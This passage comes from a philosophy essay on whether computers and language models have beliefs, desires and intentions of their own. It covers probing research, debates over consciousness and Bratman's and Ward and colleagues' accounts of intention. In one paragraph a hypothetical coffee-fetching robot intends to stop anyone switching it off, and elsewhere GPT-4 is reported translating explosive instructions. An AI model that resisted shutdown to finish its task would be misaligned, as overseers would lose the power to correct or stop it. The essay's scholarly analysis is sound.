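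Even the computer's belief has the same problem as the thermostat. If Jones has an identical twin and the camera locks on to the twin, the computer has made a mistake by the programmer's standard, but it is less clear that it has made one by any standard of its own. The case for its having its own standard would be stronger if it sometimes detected a scar, broke off and went back to searching, because it would at least be correcting itself.

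In another argument, Powers says he can think of no evidence anyone could have that a computer's internal states are *not* meaningful to it. Searching the circuits would not help, just as a brain scan would not show a man his own reasons for behaving strangely. We know other people's reasons only through outward signs such as what they say. Tollon (2019), in *Moral Encounters of the Artificial Kind*, starts from the same problem of other minds and reaches the more radical conclusion that moral agency should not require internal states at all.

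Powers's question shifts the burden of proof too far, because nobody has evidence that the thermostat's strip isn't meaningful to it either. Although nobody can observe another person's reasons directly, we have positive grounds for thinking other people have them, since they resemble us in build, origin and behaviour. We need some other positive grounds for thinking a computer does.

### The intentional stance

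Daniel Dennett thought that success in predicting a computer's behavior could be a reason to attribute beliefs and desires to it. He distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do: from its physical make-up, from what its designer built it to do, or from the assumption that it has beliefs and desires and will act sensibly on them. He called the last of these the *intentional stance*. It is the only practical choice against a good chess program, because a player cannot trace the circuits during a game but can assume that the program wants to win and knows where the pieces are. On Dennett's view, to have beliefs is just to behave in ways that the intentional stance reliably predicts.

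One objection is that we can take this stance towards anything. We could say that a lectern stays where it is because it believes it is in the best place in the world and wants to remain there. Dennett, who discussed this example himself, answered that describing the lectern this way gives us no predictions we didn't already have. Powers objects for a different reason. He wants the computer's states to be its reasons and to cause what it does, and he thinks a way of talking that observers find convenient is not enough for that.

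Christian List defends a realist version of the stance that comes closer to Powers's position. If the best explanation of a system's behaviour has to include its beliefs and goals, List thinks we have the same sort of reason to accept that they exist as we have for anything else in a good scientific explanation. On this view the vending machine has no beliefs, because "the count reached three" explains everything that "it believed it had been paid" would explain. The lethal computer with a camera is a better candidate, because anyone who knows that it is after Jones can predict that it will turn when he turns and wait when he hides, whatever hardware it runs on.

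The stance also works very well on language models, but its success with them is weaker evidence of belief. Developers train these models on an enormous amount of text written by people with beliefs and desires. A model could therefore learn to produce a believer's sentences whether or not it believed anything, which isn't true of a dog or a chess program. But researchers can measure or change any part of a language model, which they can't do with a person.

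### What researchers find inside language models

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether language models satisfy five conditions drawn from the leading philosophical theories of representation. They focus on a model's *activations*, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes text, rather than the text it produces.

According to informational theories, a state can represent something only if it carries information about it. On Dretske's strict definition, a state carries information about something only if, given the state and suitable background conditions, the probability of that thing is 1. Others require only that the state raise the probability. Researchers test for information with a *probe*, a small separate program trained to predict some fact from the activations alone. In the best-known experiment, published in 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues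 trained a language model on lists of moves in the board game Othello. They gave it neither the rules nor a picture of the board, but it learned to produce legal moves. Using only the model's activations, their probes classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%.

However, a probe can recover the board even if the model doesn't represent it. The activations might contain only the list of moves, and a probe that had learned the rules could work out the board from that. Jerry Fodor required representations to have causal powers, and researchers test for these by changing the activations. When Li and colleagues changed them to encode a different board, the model's choice of moves changed to suit it. So the model was using the information that the probe had found.

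According to structural theories, a representation must mirror the structure of what it represents, as distances on a map mirror distances on the ground. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick showed GPT-3, an early text-only model, grids of zeros containing a single 1, along with examples that described where the 1 was. After examples involving only north and east, the model could give the right answers for south and west. After examples that paired shades of red with their numerical codes, it could also match shades of blue with theirs. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found that probes could recover the locations of places and the dates of events from the activations of Llama-2, another model that had learned from text alone. A structural match alone cannot settle what a state is about, since very different things can share a structure, but it can support other evidence.

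Fodor also thought that representations must influence behaviour in ways that resemble ordinary reasoning. This condition is vaguer, and Goldstein and Levinstein look mainly for signs that models generalise instead of memorising. Othello has four possible opening moves. When Li's group removed all the games that began with one of them from the training data, the model played those games as well as the others. Neel Nanda and colleagues watched a small model learn modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. At first it got 100% of the training sums right but did badly on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it had learned a general method, in effect adding by moving round a circle, and could solve the new sums too.

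The remaining theories, called teleosemantic, are the most relevant to the problem of error. They hold that a state represents whatever it has the function of tracking, and that its function comes from a history of selection. Toads, for example, have visual states that respond to small, dark, moving things. Toads with those states caught more flies, and this history, not an engineer's purpose, makes it a mistake for the state to occur when nothing is there. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training is also a kind of selection, since it keeps the settings that reduce a model's errors. They do not think it matters that mutations are random and the adjustments in training are not.

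If they are right, a trained model, unlike the hospital program, has a standard of error that nobody wrote into it. This is the best reply to Johnson from the research on language models. Developers chose the training but not the states it produced, and they often don't know what those states are. It is still unclear what the states have the function of tracking, because training rewards a model for predicting words. A state that helps it predict what people write about ventilators might have the function of tracking ventilators, or only of tracking talk about ventilators. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that representing the world is often an efficient way to predict text, as it would be for a physics textbook. That is plausible where most of the text is true, but where most writers share a mistake, a model will predict their text better by representing the mistake.

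In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller used a successor to the Chinese Room thought experiment to highlight the gap between words and the things they refer to. Two people on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable, and a brilliant octopus taps the line. It learns the patterns in their messages well enough to impersonate one of them. Then one of the islanders invents a catapult and writes to the other about it. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus cannot know what the new word refers to, because it has never seen anything on the islands.

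Goldstein and Levinstein have no firm view about the octopus, but they don't think it proves the general point. Physicists have learned a great deal about things they cannot see by studying the patterns those things produce, and a clever enough octopus might do the same. In one study, Adam Shai and colleagues trained models on sequences generated by a process with hidden states. The models received only the sequences, but their activations came to encode how likely each hidden state was. The octopus argument also doesn't apply to the many current models that take in images as well as text.

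Other experiments have found gaps in what models learn. Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a model on New York taxi routes, and it learned to give nearly perfect directions, but the street map implicit in its answers included streets that could not exist. When the researchers closed 1% of the real streets, its accuracy fell from almost 100% to 67%. The Othello model may also be less orderly than it first appeared. A later analysis suggested that it gets from the board to its next move using thousands of narrow rules, each for a particular kind of position, rather than a few general principles. Results about what a model can't do tend to go out of date quickly because the next model often can. These two results are more durable because they show that a model can perform well, and even contain a readable map of the board, with only a patchy understanding of how things work.

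Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models represent the world. They add that the conditions for representation can be met to different degrees, and that a robot vacuum cleaner meets some of them slightly. The case for representation in some sense is strong, but condition 1 requires beliefs and desires, and a state can represent something without being either.

### From representations to beliefs and desires

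Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein have proposed four conditions that a representation must meet to count as a belief. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, list them as accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A language model in charge of the ward might have an internal state that supposedly represents that the man has withdrawn his consent. For that state to be a belief, states of its kind should usually be true. It should fit with the model's other states, so the model shouldn't also represent him as wanting to continue. It should appear however the subject comes up, whether in a legal form or a relative's email, and it should guide what the model does.

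Levinstein and Herrmann hold that whether language models have such states is largely an empirical question. They reject the argument that a system trained only to predict words could not have beliefs. Tracking truth may or may not help a system with its task, and researchers have to find out whether a particular model does it. Their experiments show that this is difficult. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had trained a probe to distinguish true statements from false ones using a model's activations. Levinstein and Herrmann found that the probe failed on sentences containing "not", so it had presumably learned to detect something other than truth.

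Later work has been more encouraging. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported in 2024 that in large enough models, true and false statements separate along a single direction in the space of activations, and that they could make a model treat a true statement as false by intervening on its activations. Another group found two directions, one that marks truth in general and one that depends on whether the sentence is affirmative or negative. Friedman and Duede see no consensus yet on whether any of this amounts to belief.

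Friedman and Duede also doubt that probes could settle the question. Experts widely believe most true statements, so a probe trained on examples of truth may have found expert opinion instead. Results also depend on the categories researchers choose. The Othello results look quite different when researchers ask which squares belong to the player whose turn it is instead of which are black. And a probe can't easily distinguish believing something from *accepting* it for some purpose, as a barrister accepts for the length of a trial that her client is innocent. We tell these apart by watching what a person does in different settings, since belief responds to evidence and stays fairly constant, while acceptance shifts with what is at stake. So Friedman and Duede think that researchers must combine work on activations with careful tests of behaviour in many contexts.

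Such tests may count against language models. Small changes in the wording of a question can alter a model's behaviour considerably, and Goldstein and Levinstein consider this instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires. One possible reply is that each conversation produces a separate agent, so the agent that wants to win at chess on Tuesday has no connection with the one that wrote poetry on Monday. There would still be beliefs and desires, but they would belong to an agent that lasts for only one conversation.

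Desires are harder to establish than beliefs, as they were for the lethal computer. When a language model works as a coding agent, it splits a task into parts, runs tests, and changes its approach when they fail. This makes it natural to say that the model wants to satisfy the specification, but the user supplied that goal, and the model's behavior also reflects its original training, its later training and its operator's instructions, which may conflict. Whether it also intends anything is a further question. Philosophers also disagree about what desire is. Most define it by its role in producing action, which a machine could presumably fill. Others connect it with pleasure, and on their view a machine without feelings could not want anything.

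### Does deliberation need consciousness?

"Conscious" here means what philosophers call *phenomenally* conscious. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is something it is like to have a toothache. *Access* consciousness requires only that a state's contents be available for reasoning, memory and similar processes. Nobody in this debate denies that a computer could have something like access consciousness.

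Johnson's five conditions do not mention consciousness, but when Behdadi and Munthe restate them, they describe the condition about internal states as "rationality and consciousness". Other philosophers have read her the same way. The two main arguments Behdadi and Munthe find in the literature for requiring consciousness are that moral decisions require it and that praise and blame make no sense without it.

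In *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency*, Kenneth Himma says that a moral agent needs two capacities. It must be able to choose its acts freely, which involves deliberating about reasons. Someone under the influence of a drug that causes irresistible rage cannot do this. It must also know right from wrong, which means having moral concepts, grasping basic principles, seeing which facts make a principle relevant (such as that a gun is loaded and points at somebody's head), and applying the principle correctly in clear cases. He argues that only a conscious being can deliberate or understand in this way, and that it would be irrational to praise or censure something that could feel neither pride nor shame.

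The step from deliberation to consciousness needs the most support. The nurse's hesitation over the switch counts in its favour. She brings to mind the man's request and then his family, weighs them, and makes up her mind. Without any awareness, this seems to be only one process causing another. But people also go to bed undecided and wake up with their minds made up, so some of the weighing must have happened while they were unaware of it. Himma's defenders could say that this counts as deliberation only because the person is conscious at other times, but they would then have to explain what that consciousness contributes.

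Himma's argument supports Johnson's position less than she claims. As Behdadi and Munthe point out, Himma thinks that machines could be conscious if they were sophisticated and humanlike enough. If so, a computer's lack of consciousness would show that it is not a moral agent now, but would not show that computers can never be moral agents.

### Moral zombies

Carissa Véliz makes a more detailed case that moral agency requires feeling. In philosophy of mind, a "zombie" is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a human being and behaves the same way, but has no experiences. In *Moral zombies* (2021), Véliz imagines zombies that act like moral agents, in that they donate to charity, betray their friends and apologise, but feel no pleasure, pain, guilt or sympathy. She argues that such creatures are incoherent as moral agents, and that algorithms resemble them in the tasks where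 algorithms replace people.

Véliz's central argument is that a thing that cannot feel cannot value anything, and a thing that values nothing cannot act for moral reasons. In one of her examples, a robot sees someone struggling with heavy groceries and offers to carry them. The person's aching arms would give a human helper a reason to act, but she says they only trigger an instruction in the robot, which has no desire to relieve the person and no idea what aching arms feel like. In another example, a woman asks a zombie to get off her foot because it hurts. The zombie steps off, but Véliz doubts that it is responding to the reason she gave, because it has never felt pain. Véliz requires an agent to have some sense of what pleasure and pain are like, but not to have felt every pain. Someone who has never given birth, for example, can sympathise with a woman in labour.

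Véliz also thinks that a machine without feeling would make practical mistakes, because it would pursue substitutes for what matters. For example, a machine programmed to avoid making people cry would refuse to vaccinate children. The programmer could add an exception for vaccination, but no list of exceptions would cover every new situation. She wrote that you cannot persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons and can only programme it one way or another. This part of her case is dated, because people now routinely change what a language model does by explaining something to it in ordinary words, and such a model doesn't need a rule about vaccinations to work out that a child's crying may be no cause for concern. Whether it responds to the explanation *as a reason* is a separate question, and her argument about feeling still applies to it.

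In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) replies by asking which of the capacities that make up moral agency need experience. In her first example, Kaitlyn acts on her belief that Switzerland is a country when she takes her passport to Zurich, but there is nothing it is like for her to have this belief. Desires can be similar. Thea can want a marker to write on the whiteboard without feeling any longing for it. Semler adds that if satisfying a desire causes pleasure, the pleasure is distinct from the desire, because causes are distinct from their effects.

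The examples are persuasive about particular beliefs and desires, but Kaitlyn and Thea are both conscious. Searle later argued that an unconscious state counts as mental only if it could in principle become conscious. Kaitlyn's belief meets that test because she can call it to mind whenever she likes, while no state of a zombie would meet it. Searle's view is probably the best way to join the two grounds for denying that computers have mental states, because it makes meaning depend on consciousness. But it is hard to see what the mere possibility of awareness adds to a belief that is already guiding someone's packing. Powers also argues that meaning doesn't require consciousness, since a book has contents without being conscious. This doesn't help him much, because a book's contents are a standard example of *derived* intentionality, and he needs to show that original intentionality doesn't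 require consciousness.

On moral concepts and understanding, Semler accepts that a being without experience would not know what pain feels like. But we also have a third-person concept of pain, which we use to think about other people's pain. A non-conscious being could know that people in pain want it to stop, that causing it is usually wrong, and how it affects what people do. It could believe that getting off the woman's foot will end her pain, and want her pain to end. Together, that belief and desire look like a moral reason, and if the being steps off because of them, it has acted for that reason. Semler argues that feelings usually move people to act morally but are not necessary, since we sometimes do the right thing while feeling nothing, or against our feelings.

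Véliz points to psychopaths, who can be highly intelligent and talk about moral arguments but lack emotions such as guilt and sympathy and cannot appreciate morality. Semler suggests that psychopaths may instead understand morality but not care to follow it, which would make them bad moral agents rather than non-agents. Semler adds that they have wider problems governing their own behaviour, which could explain their impaired response to reasons.

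The hardest point to settle is whether an agent needs at least a little experience. On Véliz's view, having felt some pain lets us understand pains we have never had. Semler doubts that our own experience helps us this much. Being sad now and then doesn't give someone an understanding of severe depression, and they may annoy a depressed friend by suggesting that it does. And we think it wrong to make an octopus suffer, although we can't imagine what its suffering is like. Semler admits that her own claim is partly speculative, since no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness.

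Véliz's view withstands these examples better than Semler allows. Someone who has had a toothache knows from experience why anybody would want pain to stop, and she may draw on that knowledge when thinking about the octopus. A zombie would have to take it on trust. But this difference concerns how deeply an agent understands its reasons, and Condition 1 requires only that the agent have them. Véliz's case that an agent without feelings can't have reasons depends on her first step, that nothing without feelings can value anything. She supports that step with Hume's view that beliefs need the help of passions to move us. But Semler relies on a Humean account of desire that identifies desires by what they do, regardless of how they feel. On that account, lacking feelings doesn't by itself prevent a machine from having reasons.

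If Powers and Semler are right, there could be moral agents that can wrong people, such as the man on the ventilator, but cannot be harmed or wronged themselves. Powers accepts this. He thinks computers are unlikely to count as moral patients on any of the usual moral theories, since they neither feel pain nor have a dignity or purpose that others must respect. He also sees nothing in the idea of acting for reasons that would require an agent to be a moral patient.

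## What an intention adds, and whether a program can have one

Even a machine with beliefs and desires of its own might not meet Johnson's first condition, which also requires an "intending to act". Some philosophers think an intention is just a certain combination of desires and beliefs. If they are right, any machine with that combination would also have the intention. Michael Bratman has given the best-known arguments against their view.

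### Bratman's account of intention

Suppose the nurse decides at noon to stop the man's ventilator that evening, after his family's afternoon visit. Six o'clock and seven seem equally good to her, and she settles on six. She still thinks seven would be just as good, but she now intends to do it at six. In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman (1984) points out that people often settle in advance on what they will do, and that this occasionally means choosing one of several options that their desires and beliefs make equally attractive. He concludes that an intention is a state of mind distinct from desire and belief.

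The nurse's decision affects what she does for the next six hours. She would reconsider it if the man's daughter told her that the record was wrong, but otherwise she treats the question as settled, which leaves her free to think about her dozen other patients. The decision also gives her new problems to solve, since she has to find a doctor who is free at six and make sure the family knows. And it rules out options that conflict with it, so if a colleague offers the man a scan at half past six, she turns it down without weighing its merits.

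Bratman (1987) developed these ideas into a general theory in which intentions are parts of plans that people make in outline and fill in as they go. His later paper *Rational Planning Agency* discusses the standards for these plans: they should be consistent, include the means to their ends, and stay fairly stable over time.

Ordinary desires don't have to be consistent in this way. Bratman can rationally want to play basketball today and to finish a paper today, even if he knows he can't do both, but he can't rationally *intend* to do both. A person's intentions should together form a plan that they could carry out in full if their beliefs were true.

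Bratman uses this standard to argue that people can do something intentionally without having intended to do exactly that. He imagines playing two video games at once, one with each hand, and trying to guide a missile into a target in each. Both games are difficult, there is a reward for hitting either target, and he knows that the machines will shut down if he is about to hit both. He tries for both anyway, and through skill he hits the first. It seems clear that he hit it intentionally. But if he must therefore have intended to hit it, he must also have intended to hit the second, because he was trying just as hard. He would then have had two intentions that he knew could not both succeed, which is irrational. Yet trying for both was sensible, because it improved his chances of hitting one. Bratman concludes that acting intentionally requires intending *something*, but not necessarily the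 thing one does. Johnson's condition is consistent with this, since it requires only that the agent's reason include some intention to act.

Bratman's list does not include feeling. Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, cites his account as one that explains intention by how it organises action and guides deliberation, without any immediate appeal to experience. Programmers have also based programs on it. Bratman helped to sketch an early design, and a family of "belief-desire-intention" programs now record their intentions alongside their beliefs and goals. Leask, in *GROVE*, describes how these programs revise their intentions to keep them consistent with their beliefs and with one another.

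A hospital program of this kind could store the entry "stop ventilator four at 18:00", look for a doctor who is free then, refuse the scan, and delete the entry if the man's record changed. The entry would serve many of the same functions as the nurse's intention. The earlier doubt about whether any of the program's entries mean anything to it would remain, and programmers would have supplied the label "intention". Still, something in a machine can play the part that Bratman describes, at least within a narrow range of tasks. Language models and other systems that learn don't come with a labelled list of this kind, so finding out what they intend, if anything, requires another method.

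### Intending an outcome and foreseeing it

The nurse knows that when she stops the ventilator, an alarm will wake the patient in the next bed, but she doesn't intend to wake him. Jeremy Bentham called such consequences "obliquely" rather than "directly" intentional. Bratman's account suggests a way to tell the two apart. If the alarm failed, the nurse wouldn't look for another way to wake the patient. She could also plan to move him to a quieter room first, which would make no sense if she intended to wake him.

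Two nurses can make the same movement with the same expectations but different intentions. One wants only to respect the man's wish. She foresees his death, but if he went on breathing without the machine, she would still have done what she set out to do. The other wants to inherit the money he has left her. If he went on breathing, her plan would have failed and she would need a new one.

In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) try to state the distinction precisely enough for a computer to use. They discuss two well-known cases. In the first, a runaway trolley is heading towards five people, and someone can pull a lever to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one man. Most people think pulling the lever is reasonable. In the second, the side track loops back to the main line, and the five survive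 only because the trolley hits the man and stops. People typically find pulling the lever less acceptable in this case.

Roughly, on Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, a person who performs an act intends an outcome if they would not have performed the act had it made no difference to whether the outcome occurred. In the first case, the person would pull the lever even if doing so had no effect on whether the man died, so they don't intend his death. In the second case, pulling the lever would be pointless unless it affected whether the trolley hit the man, so the person intends the trolley to hit him. To work out what someone would have done, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner assume that the person assigns probabilities to different accounts of what causes what, assigns a value to each possible result, and chooses the act with the highest expected value.

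### Guaranteeing the outcome

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) builds on this work and applies it to machines that learn. Under its first definition, an agent intends to cause an outcome with an action if some other action would become just as good for the agent once it was guaranteed to cause that outcome too.

In their first example, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. His alternative is to leave the garage alone. If he were guaranteed the insurance money anyway, leaving the garage alone would be at least as good for him, so he intended to get the money. If he were guaranteed only that the car would be destroyed, he would still want to start the fire, so he didn't intend to destroy the car. (The law sometimes counts a nearly certain side effect as intended, but Ward and colleagues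 deliberately leave that broader notion out.)

The definition also covers means. A robot whose job is to fetch coffee has to get beans, work the espresso machine and prevent anyone from switching it off before it has finished. If any one of these steps were guaranteed, a plan without that step would be just as good, so the robot intends each of them. It intends to stay switched on even though nobody gave it that goal and staying on is useful only for getting the coffee. This fits Bratman's point that anyone who intends an end has to settle on the means.

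An agent's view of the situation determines what it intends. Ward and colleagues retell a philosophers' story about Louis, who is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis didn't intend to kill his uncle by running over the pedestrian, because he didn't know the pedestrian was his uncle.

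The first definition fails when an agent has several reasons and none of them is enough alone. Alice gives money to charity because she wants to help people, wants her friends to think well of her, and wants the tax deduction. Suppose each benefit is worth 2 to her and the money is worth 3, so giving is worth 6 and keeping the money is worth 3. If one benefit were guaranteed whether or not she gave, keeping the money would be worth 5 and she would still give, so on the first definition she intends none of the three. If two were guaranteed, keeping the money would be worth 7 and she would keep it.

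The second definition therefore allows an outcome to be intended as part of a set, provided that no smaller set within it would be enough. Each benefit belongs to a pair that passes, so Alice intends all three. The charity also signs her up for a newsletter, which is worth nothing to her. It can be dropped from any set that passes, so she doesn't intend it.

The final refinement is needed because an agent can intend an outcome in some circumstances and not in others. A spy sends enemy submarines false directions to lead them into a minefield, which may lie to the east or the west. When the minefield is in the east, he intends them to go east. If his signal fails to arrive and a submarine wanders into the mines by chance, he didn't intentionally cause that, since it would have happened whatever he had sent. The third definition accordingly guarantees the outcomes only in certain *settings*,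 meaning ways that chance might have turned out, and it requires the set of settings to be as small as possible too. For an action *a*, an alternative *a′*, a set of outcomes *y* and a set of settings *w*, the central requirement is:

expected utility of *a* ≤ expected utility of *a′* with *y* guaranteed in *w*

### The recommender example

Ward and colleagues apply the full definition to a program that recommends videos. Half of its users want comedy and half want drama. The program can show comedy, drama or addictive content, and a user watches if the content is addictive or matches their taste. The program's utility is 1 if the user watches and 0 if not.

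Suppose the program always shows addictive content. Everyone watches, so its expected utility is 1. If it always showed comedy instead, only the comedy lovers would watch, and its expected utility would be 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. But if the drama lovers were guaranteed to watch as well, showing comedy would also have an expected utility of 1, the same as showing addictive content. So when a user prefers drama, the program intends them to watch.

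Suppose the addictive videos also keep users up late, and that this doesn't affect the program's utility. Guaranteeing that users stay up late wouldn't make more of them watch comedy, so the alternative would still earn only 0.5.

| What the program does | Comedy lover | Drama lover | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always shows addictive content | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always shows comedy | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
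| Always shows comedy, and drama lovers are guaranteed to watch | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always shows comedy, and users are guaranteed to stay up late | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The comedy lovers would watch comedy anyway, so we don't need to guarantee that they watch. To show that the program intended *them* to watch, we have to compare its behaviour with always showing drama. The calculation is the same, with the tastes swapped.

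If some users fall asleep with the app running and the program gets credit for it, the program doesn't intend them to "watch", because they would have done so whatever it showed. Ward and colleagues say that this corrects a mistake in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intending a particular result, which requires that result to be the best one possible. If the best result is a sleeping user, then under that definition the program would intend people to watch only when they were asleep.

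Ward and colleagues also prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if a path of arrows in a causal diagram leads from its decision through that outcome to something it values. Engineers could use this result without any arithmetic. If nothing the program values depends on how much sleep its users get, the program can't intend to keep them awake.

Under this definition, whether an agent intended an outcome can depend on what someone decides the agent could have done instead. The program in the example could have matched each user's taste, which would also have earned 1. If that were the only alternative listed, it would already be just as good without any outcome being guaranteed, and the definition would imply that the program didn't intend anyone to watch.

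The definition can also make intentions implausibly narrow. In the trolley case with the loop, the trolley stops because it *hits* the man. Guaranteeing his death in some other way wouldn't save the other five, so by this definition the person at the lever intended to hit him but didn't intend to kill him. Most people would find that hard to accept as a defence. Philosophers have long struggled with this problem, and it affects human beings as much as machines.

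### Inferring intentions from behaviour

Applying the definition directly requires knowing what the agent values and what it believes about cause and effect. Researchers can rarely learn this by inspecting a trained system, so Ward and colleagues propose a behavioural test. They bring about an outcome in advance and see whether the system changes what it does. If it does, that is evidence that it intended the outcome. They prove that the test agrees with their definition for a system that responds to every such change in the best possible way and departs from its usual behaviour only when it gains by doing so.

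They first apply the test to programs that play CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. Other researchers had trained one program on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they put a coin directly in front of this program, it carried on to the end of the level, so it can't have intended to get the coin. A program trained with coins in many places did change course.

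Ward and colleagues then test GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. A user who thinks they are having a heart attack asks whether to chew an aspirin. GPT-4 tells them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user adds that an ambulance is on its way, GPT-4 recommends the aspirin. By the researchers' test, GPT-4 intended its first answer to get the user emergency help.

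In another case, GPT-4 is instructed to make the user say "banana". It drops hints about a long yellow fruit and stops once the user says the word. If the user says "apple", it keeps hinting, so it didn't intend the user to say "apple". When GPT-4 is told that the user will say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it first tries to get the user to say "monkey".

A third case shows how the test can go wrong. GPT-4 translates French instructions for making C-4, an explosive, into English, but refuses if the user adds "I already know how to make C-4". Taken at face value, this means that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user how to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that it may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, much as Louis failed to recognise his uncle. Or it may have recognised them all along, and the explicit mention led it to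 put being harmless ahead of being helpful. More generally, the usual way to guarantee an outcome for a language model is to say in the prompt that it has happened, and those words may also affect the model in other ways.

### Does every optimiser have intentions?

Ward and colleagues acknowledge that their behavioural test may attribute intentions to "a very broad range of systems". A thermostat passes because it leaves the heating off if we guarantee that the room will be warm. The simple hospital program fails because it sends its shutdown signal even when the ventilator has already stopped, but it passes if a programmer adds one line that makes it check the ventilator first.

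One response is to accept this but attribute only modest intentions. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, follows Daniel Dennett in allowing that it may be useful to treat a thermostat as having beliefs and desires. But a thermostat can't distinguish rooms and temperatures from other things, so the most it can believe is that "the something is too something". Ward and colleagues similarly think their test is more appropriate the better a system fits the model of a rational agent. This graded approach seems reasonable for a scale from thermostats to people, but it doesn't show where on the scale a system begins to have the kind of intention Johnson had in mind.

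A harder case is a printed first-aid chart that reads, "Have you called an ambulance? If not, call one now. If so, chew an aspirin." Its advice changes the same way GPT-4's did, yet any intention belongs to whoever wrote the chart. Ward and colleagues could correctly reply that GPT-4 adapts to thousands of situations and the chart to only one. But then most of the evidence for GPT-4's intentions comes from its general flexibility, and very little from the change in its advice about aspirin.

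The definition also leaves out most of what Bratman thought was distinctive about intention. It derives an agent's intentions from what the agent values and believes, which is close to the view he rejected. Ward and colleagues say that it covers commitment because it applies to an agent's whole policy, including what the agent will do later. But an agent can follow a policy by recalculating the best move at every moment. Unlike the nurse who has chosen six o'clock, such an agent doesn't need to settle in advance what it will do.

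Bratman's video games show the difference. On the definition by Ward and colleagues, the player intends, in each setting, to hit whichever of the two targets he hits in that setting. Bratman says the player intends neither. Both descriptions seem right, because Ward and colleagues are describing what the player was aiming at, while Bratman is describing what he had settled on. Ward and colleagues themselves distinguish the intention *with which* someone acts from an intention for the future.

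Their definition is most useful for answering a narrower question than Johnson's. If a machine acts for reasons, the definition helps identify which effects were among those reasons and which were side effects. It can't show that the machine has reasons, because it assumes that the machine values some things and has a view about what causes what.

### The dispute over language models

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, examine the view that a model is like a library or a photocopier, passing on what people have written without any beliefs, desires or intentions of its own. They think this view can explain more than one might expect. A photocopied page about Shakespeare refers to Shakespeare because somebody wrote the original about him. A model's new sentences can inherit meaning in a similar way, because the model takes its words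 from human writing and combines them in ways that depend on that writing having been intelligible.

New names are harder for the view to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a real historical figure, invent a new name for the person and give some facts about them. GPT-4 described "Marion Starlight", who was born in the 18th century, criticised the French monarchy in a famous pamphlet, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety, and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. This is apparently Robespierre. If nobody had called him Marion Starlight before, the name couldn't have inherited its reference from earlier uses. On a standard theory from Saul Kripke, a new name refers to someone because whoever introduces it intends to use it for that person.

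Perhaps the intention belonged to one of the people involved. Lederman and Mahowald consider four candidates:

- **The people who rated the model's answers during training.** They expect that models without this kind of training could do the task well enough too.
- **The developers.** A team might build the same model only to measure how probable various sentences are, and it would seem odd if its output then meant nothing.
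- **The user who wrote the prompt.** A program that strings words together at random might happen to produce the same prompt.
- **The reader.** This is the most promising option, but it makes meaning too easy to come by. If a species of frog evolved a croak that sounded like "rain" and made it only before wet weather, listeners could learn something from it, but the frogs wouldn't be speaking English.

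The remaining possibility is that the model had the intention itself. Lederman and Mahowald think the example provides some evidence for this, especially if one agrees with Dennett that a system has beliefs and intentions if they explain its behaviour well. They also have some sympathy with the alternative view that the invented name doesn't refer to anyone.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) defend a much stronger version of that answer in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They agree that meaning depends on intentions, and argue that because language models have no suitable intentions, nothing the models write has any meaning. In their view, we only pretend it does, as we might if an ant traced a sentence in the sand. The frogs are not a counterexample to their view, since they don't think a reader's interpretation gives text real meaning. But they have to say the same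 about a model's most ordinary and useful answers as about Marion Starlight.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye explain the role of intentions with an example. Sita sees a sports bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying mammal, and says that a bat is stuck there. Everyone else can see what it is, so they assume that she means the sporting kind. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to agree that what she said was false, and they conclude that her intention helps to fix what "bat" meant. This intention needn't be conscious. It is enough that her thought about a flying mammal explains why she said what she did.

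Hattiangadi and Schoubye give several reasons why a language model can't have even an implicit intention. One is that a model converts text into numbers, and the numbers for "bat" are the same whichever kind of bat the text is about. That is true only at the first step. As Goldstein and Levinstein explain, each layer of the model then updates a word's numbers based on the words before it, so "bat" can end up with quite different numbers in a sentence about cricket than in one about caves. If one of these updated sets of numbers helps explain the model's next words, it begins to look like the implicit intention that Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe.

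Another reason is that developers train models to predict the next piece of text, so if a model intends anything, it intends to do that. But the coffee robot intends to get the beans as well as to fetch the coffee. Similarly, a model that intended to make good predictions could also intend to keep the two kinds of bat apart, if doing so is a means to good predictions.

In their strongest argument, Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine a community whose sentences have the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If the statistical patterns in the community's writing were also the same, a model trained on it would be identical to one trained on English, so what the sentences mean seems to make no difference to the model. This is a real challenge to the idea that models respond to meaning. However, a brain that received the same signals from very different surroundings would presumably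 also develop in the same way, and few people conclude that brains have no thoughts about their surroundings. So Hattiangadi and Schoubye haven't shown that language models can't have intentions. Lederman and Mahowald's case that they can is also fairly weak, since it depends on the judgment that "Marion Starlight" refers to Robespierre.

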